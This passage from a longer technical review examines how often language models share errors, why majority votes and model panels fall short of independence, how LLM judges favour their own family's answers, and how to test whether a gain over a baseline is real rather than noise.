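Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on the same input and uses the majority's output. In theory, this makes failures extremely rare if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

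Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that shared tests would not remove shared faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared their output with a reference version.

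The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

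Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain this, because the common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result when precision is limited. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in either of two orders. That fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

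Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence assumption was false for this problem, but they did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 joint failures within each language, so the joint failures occurred on nearly the same inputs in all three. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures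 to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear prompt could presumably mislead several chatbots in the same way.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. However, these figures compare trios with the average program, not the best one. Any trio with two faultless programs never fails, whatever the third outputs, and a developer who could identify a faultless program wouldn't need the vote.

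### How much the errors of language models overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if models picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people who answer incorrectly would also tend to choose those.

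Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both would in effect be getting one model.

Having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was also associated with a rate about 5.5 points higher, even when the models came from different developers. Using CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

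The trend reduces the benefit of combining the best models available, but it doesn't make strong pairs worse than weak ones. Two models with 4 percent error and a φ of 0.7 fail together on 2.8 percent of questions, about half as often as the earlier pair with 10 percent error and a φ of 0.5. The cause of the trend is unclear. Better models have stopped making the careless mistakes that tend to differ between models, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

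Choosing models from different families doesn't reliably reduce the overlap in their errors, although Lu and colleagues found that checking worked best between families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's. The study also replaced the large Qwen model's verdicts with those of other arrangements. The arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the large Qwen model's (error consistency 0.34) gained 10.0 points, and the one whose errors overlapped most (0.65) gained 3.0. With only six arrangements, this is only suggestive evidence that less overlap leads to larger gains.

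*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models used as judges, likewise found that using models from different families did not consistently make their errors differ. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point also did little to make its errors differ. Two such versions had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models in the same collection averaged 0.24.

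The highest correlation in this literature comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to about 1.3 independent forecasters.

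This 0.77 is a correlation between forecast errors, not a φ, and it is less alarming than it looks. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Every model's error therefore includes the same outcome, so when an event happens, all forecasts below 100 percent are too low. Two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened. The real models did better than random guessing, which reduces the correlation caused by the shared outcome, so they probably do share some errors. Computing the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would give a clearer answer.

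### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent, the weakest scored 57.7 percent, and the average was 74.6 percent. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

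The paper attributes the result to shared errors, reporting that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found for pairs, because it seems to pool all the models that failed on a question, in which case a question that only one model missed would count as full agreement. But the gap between 98 and 84 percent leaves little doubt that the errors overlapped heavily.

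The vote lost to Gemini partly because the members' failures overlapped, and partly because the members differed greatly in ability but their votes counted equally. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and it scored almost ten points higher than the average member.

At least one model was right on 300 of the 305 questions, or 98.4 percent. Manrique and colleagues describe this as knowledge that the group has but that voting fails to recover. No real system could expect to reach this accuracy, because it would have to pick out a correct answer whenever any model gave one, without the answer key used in the test.

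The figure also rises with the number of models, even if they answer at random. If fifteen people guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 98.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), slightly above the 98.4 percent for the 15 models. A vote among those people would be right only a quarter of the time. So 98.4 percent is a ceiling on what choosing among these answers could achieve, and it is almost no guide to how close a system could get.

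*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar gap on questions about images. A vote of 17 models scored 86.7 percent and the best single model scored 86.3 percent, but at least one model was right on 95.1 percent of the questions. On 2.5 percent, the vote was wrong although the best model was right. Five of the models belonged to one family, and their shared errors could outvote the best model.

### A panel of models that beat repeated sampling

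Liu got a much better result from agreement between models. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and the baseline applied self-consistency to those twelve. The alternative had DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the problem once without seeing the twelve solutions, then returned the candidate whose answer matched those of most of the three models.

| Test | Problems | Most common of Qwen's answers | Answer chosen by the panel | At least one of Qwen's answers right |
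|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The panel did better on every test, though the gain on GPQA Diamond could be due to chance. However, it used three extra calls to models that may be better than Qwen. On AIME 2024, a vote over twelve answers from DeepSeek alone scored 63.3 percent, more than the panel scored with Qwen's answers.

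Another of Liu's experiments removes that advantage to measure the benefit of different errors. It compares several answers from one model with the same number of answers from different models, averaged so that the members are equally accurate in both cases. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, using different models added 12.5 to 16.7 points. On AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

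Some of the scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-235B gave a right answer in at least one of twelve attempts on only 48.9 percent of MMLU-Pro questions, whereas a much older Llama model in Wunderlich and colleagues' study scored 64.3 percent with a single answer per question. The prompts and questions differed, but the scoring program may also have marked some right answers wrong, and these would be counted as errors that the models share.

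### Why agreement has a limit

Liu explains the results with a model that needs three numbers: the average accuracy a, the error correlation ρ (which plays the part of φ), and the chance s that a model that fails gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. Each problem has a difficulty, which is the same for every model and makes their errors correlate. If M models answer, the chance that they all agree on the same wrong answer is:

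s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × …, with M factors in brackets and k = 1/ρ − 1

For two models with 90 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, k is 1. The brackets give 0.1 × 1.1/2, or 5.5 percent, the same joint failure rate as before. For four such models they give 3.0 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the models were independent. If s is 0.8, all four give the same wrong answer 1.2 percent of the time, and no rule that relies on agreement can detect those errors.

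On seven tests, this model's predictions differed from the panel's measured accuracy by 2.8 points on average. To make these predictions, a tester has to estimate the three numbers from questions with known answers. For tests such as MMLU-Pro, where several wrong options are popular among models, Liu also had to replace s with a separate chance for each of those options.

Agreement among all four models was a much stronger sign of a correct answer on MATH-500 than on GPQA Diamond. When all four gave the same answer on MATH-500, it was right 99.5 percent of the time. On GPQA Diamond, they agreed on only 26 of 198 questions, and the scoring program marked 20 of those 26 answers right. In one of the answers marked wrong, all four gave a chemical energy per mole, the usual textbook unit, but the answer key gave it per gram.

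Adding more models doesn't bring the error rate to zero if they tend to fail on the same questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses true-or-false questions using a statistical model in which a hidden factor makes some questions hard for every AI model. If each AI model is 90 percent accurate and the hidden correlation between them is 0.5, the error rate stays above 3.5 percent however many are added, whereas with independent errors it would approach zero.

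They also prove that choosing the most accurate models is the best policy if errors are independent, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose model A fails on 100 of 1,000 questions. A partner that fails on 80 and has a φ of 0.8 with A correctly answers 27 of the 100 questions A fails. A weaker partner that fails on 150 and has a φ of 0.1 with A correctly answers 74 of them. But the weaker partner also fails on 124 questions that A gets right, compared with 7 for the stronger partner, so the weaker one helps only if the system can tell which of the two models to believe.

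### When both findings can be true

Liu mainly compared the panel with repeated answers from one of its members, while Manrique and colleagues compared the Colombian vote with the best of 15 models. A group can easily beat the first baseline and lose to the second. Liu notes that a plain vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal in ability. On a programming test where the four models scored between 81.1 and 93.3 percent alone, the panel's choice scored 90.9 percent.

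The answer format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. A wrong answer to a competition problem can be almost any number, so independent mistakes rarely match and the right answer can win with few votes. On a question with four options, two models that each pick a wrong option at random will match a third of the time. Most of the Colombian questions also test knowledge of particular legal rules. If several models don't know a rule, they may all choose the same wrong option because it sounds right, whereas they are less likely to make the same slip in a long calculation.

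Agreement between models should therefore be most useful when the models are about equally good, their wrong answers differ, and nobody knows which model is best. Liu stresses the last condition, because models can vote without an answer key. But a developer who has a few hundred questions with known answers can check all three conditions, and may find that one model is good enough to use alone.

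## Scoring the answers without favouring one side

Shared errors can also distort the test. When the answers are letters, reports or advice, a tester often uses a separate model, called a judge, to score them. The judge may make the same mistakes as the system under test or favour the same style. Scoring errors that affect every arm equally make a real difference harder to see, and errors that favour a particular arm can create a difference that doesn't exist.

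### From exact answers to opinions

Exact scoring needs the least judgement. A program compares a number or letter with the answer key, or runs code against a set of tests, regardless of which model wrote the answer. These scores can support a claim that a second model raises the share of right answers to questions of that kind, but they can't show that the reasoning was sound or that code works in cases the tests don't cover. A scoring program can also favour one side by accident, as in the self-review tests where it couldn't read many of the first answers.

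Experts can score work that has no single right answer, as long as they don't know which arm produced it. They should also score it before seeing any model's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see the machine's assessment first usually agree with it, even when it is wrong. Trained people also disagree with one another. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, and the two whose ratings they kept agreed on only 66.5 percent of the pairs. Expert scores can support a claim about quality, but detecting a small gain may take a lot of expensive work.

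A model judge with a reference answer has an easier task, because it mainly has to decide whether two texts agree. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions agreed with human raters 88.3 percent of the time. It rejected an answer that the raters accepted in 10.8 percent of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in 0.9 percent. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar imbalance, with 66 overly strict errors and 5 overly lenient ones among 624 answers, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong. If one arm gives more right answers that are missing from the references, most of the overly strict errors will count against that arm.

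The judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. Real references are rarely as implausible as random replacements, but a judge's own information can be wrong or outdated, and the reference matters most in those cases.

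Without a reference answer, a judge has only its own knowledge and preferences. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small models rate, from 1 to 5, answers known to be right or wrong. When the judges saw the correct answer, right answers averaged 4.90 and wrong ones 1.60. Without it, the averages were 3.91 and 2.32. Ratings made without a reference can show that a judge prefers one arm's text, which is useful if the tester has checked that users prefer it too, but they can't show on their own that the answers are more accurate.

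### How a judge can create a false gain

Suppose model A drafts 100 letters of advice and model B reviews them. Two judges, one from B's model family and one from a family unrelated to A or B, then compare the original and reviewed versions of every letter. An unchanged letter counts as half a win for each version.

| What B's review did | Letters | Wins for the reviewed version, judge from B's family | Wins for the reviewed version, outside judge |
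|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Added an error that B's whole family makes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Added an error that both judges notice | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Only made the letter longer and smoother | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| Changed nothing | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 47 |

The judge from B's family scored the reviewed letters ahead of the originals by 63 wins to 37, while the outside judge scored the originals ahead by 53 to 47. The outside judge was right, because B corrected 12 letters and spoiled 18. But if the outside judge had made the same mistake as B's family, it would have scored the reviewed letters ahead by 57 to 43.

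Kim and colleagues measured the effect of shared mistakes by having one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. It gave too little credit to more accurate models. A weak judge can therefore hide a real gain if the combined system correctly answers questions that the judge gets wrong.

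A reviewer often adds length and polish, which judges tend to reward. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Longer answers may be more complete, so some of that rise may be deserved. A judge can also exaggerate an improvement that people do see. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) used a model to tidy code that software had reconstructed from finished programs. A judge and a human rater mostly agreed on which versions were better, but the gap between the raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. That comparison used only 20 pairs and one rater.

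The judge's verdict can also change if it sees the discussion behind an answer. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate identical answers with and without the comments that the answering model had read. When the comments were visible, Mistral's ratings tended to be higher if all the comments were right and lower if all were wrong. GPT-4o and three other judges tended to do the opposite. A debate could therefore appear better or worse than a vote just because the judge read the transcript.

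### Recent measurements of family preference

When a judge prefers answers from its own model family, it is hard to tell whether the judge is biased or the answers are better. Awuni and colleagues separated the two by having judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare the same answers. The answers came from the same four families, but no judge scored its own answers. Each judge compared six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders of presentation, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, each answer received half a win.

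The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent of the possible wins in their comparisons, 7.6 points more than the 54.4 percent the other three judges gave them. Comparing the 62.0 percent with the Qwen judge's average for other families' answers, 46.0 percent, would overstate its bias at 16 points, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers well. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent, also 7.6 points more than the other judges did (42.1 percent). Its own scores don't show this bias, because it gave other families' answers 50.1 percent.

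Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with each token about twice as probable on average. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that familiarity contributes to the preference.

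An average family preference of 6.7 points is enough to reverse a close result. If outside judges prefer a reviewed answer 47 percent of the time, a judge from the reviewer's family might prefer it about 54 percent of the time. Compared with a panel balanced across the four families, a panel with one judge from the same family as one candidate changed 18.5 percent of outcomes. Family preference doesn't explain all of those changes, because removing a family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes.

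The models in that study are old and fairly small, but Ansari and colleagues tested much newer ones. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them about 4.7.

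Hiding the models' names did little to prevent this. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the rankings on 200 of the questions with the names visible, the preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. It also remained when they removed the scoring criteria. The type of score mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A tester who looked only at points would have concluded that it underrated its own answers.

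Both studies compare judges with one another, so they can't show which judge is right about a particular answer. GPT-5.6 Sol may have ranked its own answers highly because it recognised correct details that the other judges missed. The physicians had not finished their blinded review of the medical answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

Reference texts don't necessarily remove a judge's preference for its own output either. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models describe images and score the captions, including their own. After adjusting for the quality of each model's captions and how each judge used the scale, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions, whether or not they had human-written captions for comparison.

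### How much of the preference is real

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the evidence for self-preference instead shows that judges make mistakes on hard questions. If a model can't solve a problem, it may be unable to tell its own wrong answer from another model's right one. If it then chooses its own answer, that would be a poor guess, and it might have chosen any other wrong answer just as readily.

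A control for self-preference replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and keeps the question and the better answer the same. Only the judge's extra preference for its own wrong answer counts as self-preference. On academic questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer a 62.0 percent chance of being chosen over a right one. The chance for other models' wrong answers was about 42.7 percent, so self-preference was 19.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35.5 and 35.2 percent, so there was almost no self-preference.

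Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured bias remained on average, and it stayed statistically significant in 51 percent of cases. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists, and their results varied widely between judges. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than those of other models, while some of the larger Qwen and Llama models still clearly preferred their own answers. For tasks without definite answers, the study also relied on other models to decide which answer was worse.

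If most of the bias comes from judges that can't recognise a right answer, replacing a judge with an equally weak one from another model family won't help much. A more accurate judge or a good reference answer would help more.

The same kind of error could explain part of what Awuni and colleagues found. A judge that often contradicts itself gives every family close to half the wins, which helps weak families and hurts strong ones. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and was also the most consistent judge, so it would have given its own answers more wins than the other judges did even without bias. By a rough calculation, this accounts for about one of the 6.7 points, assuming that a judge's preferences weaken in proportion to how often it contradicts itself. Inconsistency can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because random ranking would have put its answers near the middle, where the other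 judges put them.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models choose from ready-made story elements. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 elements from a list of 200, then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. But the difference was only 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

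Chae and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity is not an important cause of self-preference. But the selections contained no text written by the models, so a preference for familiar wording could not have appeared. The result is compatible with the preferences that Awuni and Ansari found in ordinary answers.

In a second experiment, the prompt labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of which model had made them. In a smaller test on research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Labels therefore affect scores, even though Ansari and colleagues found little effect from model names. Perhaps a judge doesn't always recognise its own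 name, while "your own" is unambiguous.

Some evaluations find that the choice of judge makes little difference. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families scored 200 outputs, and none favoured its own family by more than 1.2 percentage points. All three ranked the tested models in the same order. *WorldBench* (2026) also found the same ranking of agents with three judges and with human scores. Changing the judge is least likely to matter when the criteria are specific and the systems' scores are far apart. Adding a second model often raises the score by only a few points, so the choice of judge may still matter when measuring its benefit.

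### A scoring procedure

A tester can avoid most of these problems by scoring against exact answers wherever the task allows it. For other tasks, the judges should come from outside the family of every model in the test, including reviewers, aggregators and the base models behind them. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, so choosing a judge from a different brand is not enough if its errors overlap heavily with those of a model in the test.

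Every judge should score every arm on the same questions. Otherwise, an arm could do better just because it had a more lenient judge. If no capable outside judge is available, the tester can also use these scores to measure family preference, as Awuni and colleagues did, by comparing how much support different judges give the same arm's answers.

Several judges are better than one, but their errors overlap too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families. By its formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors, three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The analysis should therefore count each question, rather than each vote, as one observation.

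The judges should see the question, any source documents and the final answer, but no model names, authorship labels or record of the discussion. A judge needs the source documents to notice when an answer conflicts with them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), systems that revised their work to satisfy a judge without the source documents ended up with worse output on two of three collections of texts.

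The order of the answers should be random, or each judge should see every pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' test, swapping the order changed 55.4 percent of verdicts. If a judge made only random errors, picking its preferred answer with probability p each time, the chance of two different verdicts would be 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50 percent. The Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8 percent of pairs, so it must have been relying heavily on position.

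To check whether length affected the scores, the tester can compare the arms again using only pairs of answers that are similar in length. A more direct check is to add an arm in which model A is told to make its own drafts as long and polished as the reviewed versions without changing their content. If the judges like these rewrites as much as the versions B reviewed, the apparent gain probably came from presentation.

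Finally, people should score a random sample of answers from each arm without knowing where they came from. This shows how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Let t be the share of right answers that it accepts, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and p the true share of right answers. The judge then accepts a share s = tp + f(1 − p) of all answers, so:

p = (s − f)/(t − f)

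*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two rates in a more elaborate estimate. The tester has to measure them separately for each arm. Suppose that A alone and A with B are both right 70 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers from either arm. It accepts 20 percent of A's wrong answers but 40 percent of the pair's, because it shares some of B's mistakes. The judge would then accept 72.5 percent of A's answers and 78.5 percent of the pair's, a false gain of six points. Using each arm's own rates in the formula gives 70 percent for both. Using the average rate for wrong answers, 30 percent, for both arms gives 65.4 and 74.6 percent, which increases the false gain to more than nine points.

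The sample of human scores can't be tiny. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no method of correcting the judge's bias can more than halve the number of human scores needed. This is a serious limit for developers testing the strongest models, because a more accurate judge may not exist.

The results should include each judge's scores as well as the average. If the ranking depends on the judge, the final ranking has to come from the human scores. If there are too few human scores for that, nobody yet knows whether the second model helped.

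## Telling a real difference from noise

Even with perfect scoring, one system can beat another by luck. The test may happen to contain questions that suit it, or its models may produce better answers than usual in that run. A tester can estimate how large a gap luck alone would usually produce, and the estimate is much more precise when every system answers the same questions.

### The questions on which the arms differ

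If two arms answer different sets of questions, the winner may just have had the easier set. Giving both arms the same questions removes that problem. The only evidence about which arm is better then comes from the questions that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong.

McNemar's test uses only the questions that one arm answered correctly and the other did not. It assumes that neither arm is better, so each of these questions is equally likely to favor either arm, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

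On the 100 olympiad problems in Tanveer's experiment, review by gpt-oss-20b fixed 12 answers and spoiled none. If review were equally likely to fix or spoil an answer, this would be like getting 12 heads in 12 coin tosses. The chance of that is 1 in 4,096, and the chance of 12 tails is the same, so p is 2/4,096, or 0.0005. Self-review fixed 9 answers and spoiled 3. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 299 have nine or more heads and another 299 have nine or more tails, so p is 598/4,096, or 0.146. Both calculations leave out the other 88 problems because review neither fixed nor spoiled those answers.

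One reviewer produced a significant gain and the other didn't, but that doesn't show the first is better. Testing that requires comparing the two directly, and Tanveer reports a p-value of 0.238 for the difference. With a gap of six problems, this p-value implies that gpt-oss-20b's reviews did better on 12 problems and self-review did better on 6. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven almost a quarter of the time.

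The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that the same mistake is possible with results that look much further apart. Suppose two identical experiments give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most people would call the first very strong evidence and ignore the second. The first estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.3, where a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error. The estimates are therefore 1.5 standard errors apart. But the difference between them has a standard error 1.4 times as large as each estimate's own, so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which chance often produces.

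### How many questions a test needs

A test's power is the chance that it will give a significant result if the difference is real. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. For a paired test, the number of questions needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/g²

Here d is the share of the n questions on which the arms differ, and g is the true gain. Each question adds 1 to the new arm's lead, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged, so the standard error of the average lead is about √(d/n). The average lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If g is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, 80 percent of tests will give a significant result.

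Suppose the arms differ on 10 percent of questions and the true gain from the second model is 2 percentage points. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.10/0.02², or about 1,960 questions. The arms would then differ on about 196 questions. On average, the arm with the second model would be right on 118 of these and the other arm on 78.

| Questions on which the arms differ | To detect a 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain |
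|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 1,740 |

If two systems score about 70 percent and answer separate sets of questions, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 8,240 questions per system. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many questions were needed with separate sets and with a shared set for 40 pairs of real results. Giving both systems the same questions typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15.

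Two comparisons on the same number of questions can have quite different statistical power if the systems being compared disagree more often in one than in the other. A small pilot test can estimate this disagreement rate, d. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examined several additions to systems that answer questions about videos. A 3.0-point gain from one addition was stronger evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from another, because the first addition changed far fewer answers.

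Even very large tests can't separate systems that are nearly equal. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80 percent power. On another test with 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 when calculated with an approximation and 0.054 with the exact coin-toss probabilities.

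The exact version is safer for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error-bar formulas understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Are leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points real?

In Wunderlich and colleagues' test on 1,000 questions, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. Both leads were smaller than the margin of error of about 3 points, but that margin applies to a single method's score. If the methods had answered separate sets of questions, the interval for the difference between two scores would have been about ±4 points, and neither lead would have been significant.

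The methods answered the same questions, so a paired analysis could be more decisive. Mixture-of-agents got 27 more questions right than voting. By the exact test, that lead is significant if the two methods differed on no more than 175 questions (for example, if only mixture-of-agents was right on 101 and only voting was right on 74). Debate got 13 more right than voting, which is significant only if they differed on no more than 37. Debate and voting both sample their answers at random, so they probably differed on more than 37 of the 1,000 questions. A paired test might therefore confirm the lead of mixture-of-agents, but probably not that of debate.

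Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals can overlap, but they see a clear pattern because similar results appeared with neighbouring settings, another model size and another benchmark. The second benchmark is useful evidence because it has different questions. The neighbouring settings add less evidence because they used the same 1,000 questions. If those questions happened to suit mixture-of-agents, all its versions would have scored higher.

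### Running the baseline against itself

An unchanged system can give different results from one run to the next. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same Qwen3-8B model 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so 7.5 percent were graded differently the second time (95 percent interval 4.6 to 12.0). Two repeats of the comparison gave 8.0 and 4.5 percent.

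Most of these changes came from the server handling many requests together. Between runs, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests ran at once, compared with four when requests ran one at a time. Testers who use a company's service can't control how it combines their requests with other customers', so some of this noise will remain.

A developer can measure the noise by running the baseline twice with the same settings and counting the answers that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Without this check, the developer could blame a reviewer model for spoiling nine answers, or credit it with fixing six, when those answers would have changed anyway.

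Random changes go in both directions, so they don't favour either arm in McNemar's test, but they make a real gain harder to detect. If a reviewer produces a 2-point gain and changes the result on 5 percent of questions, detecting the gain takes about 980 questions. If random changes alter the result on another 7.5 percent of questions, it takes about 2,450.

Noise favours the new system if the tester tries it only on questions that the old one got wrong, because the new system can correct wrong answers but has no chance to get a previously right answer wrong. Xu and colleagues found this effect in a statistic meant to show whether training had taught a model to solve new problems. The statistic counted problems that the model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. When they compared two runs of a model that had not received this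 training, it appeared to have learned to solve 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first run.

All seven false gains were single lucky successes, so requiring at least two successes eliminated them in that comparison. But across 110 comparisons between runs of the same model, even this stricter rule produced false gains on 5.8 percent of the problems. With only four baseline runs, the estimate of this error could range from 2.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on which four were used. A developer therefore needs several baseline runs to know how much noise to expect. In this study, nine runs were enough to keep the estimate within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven.

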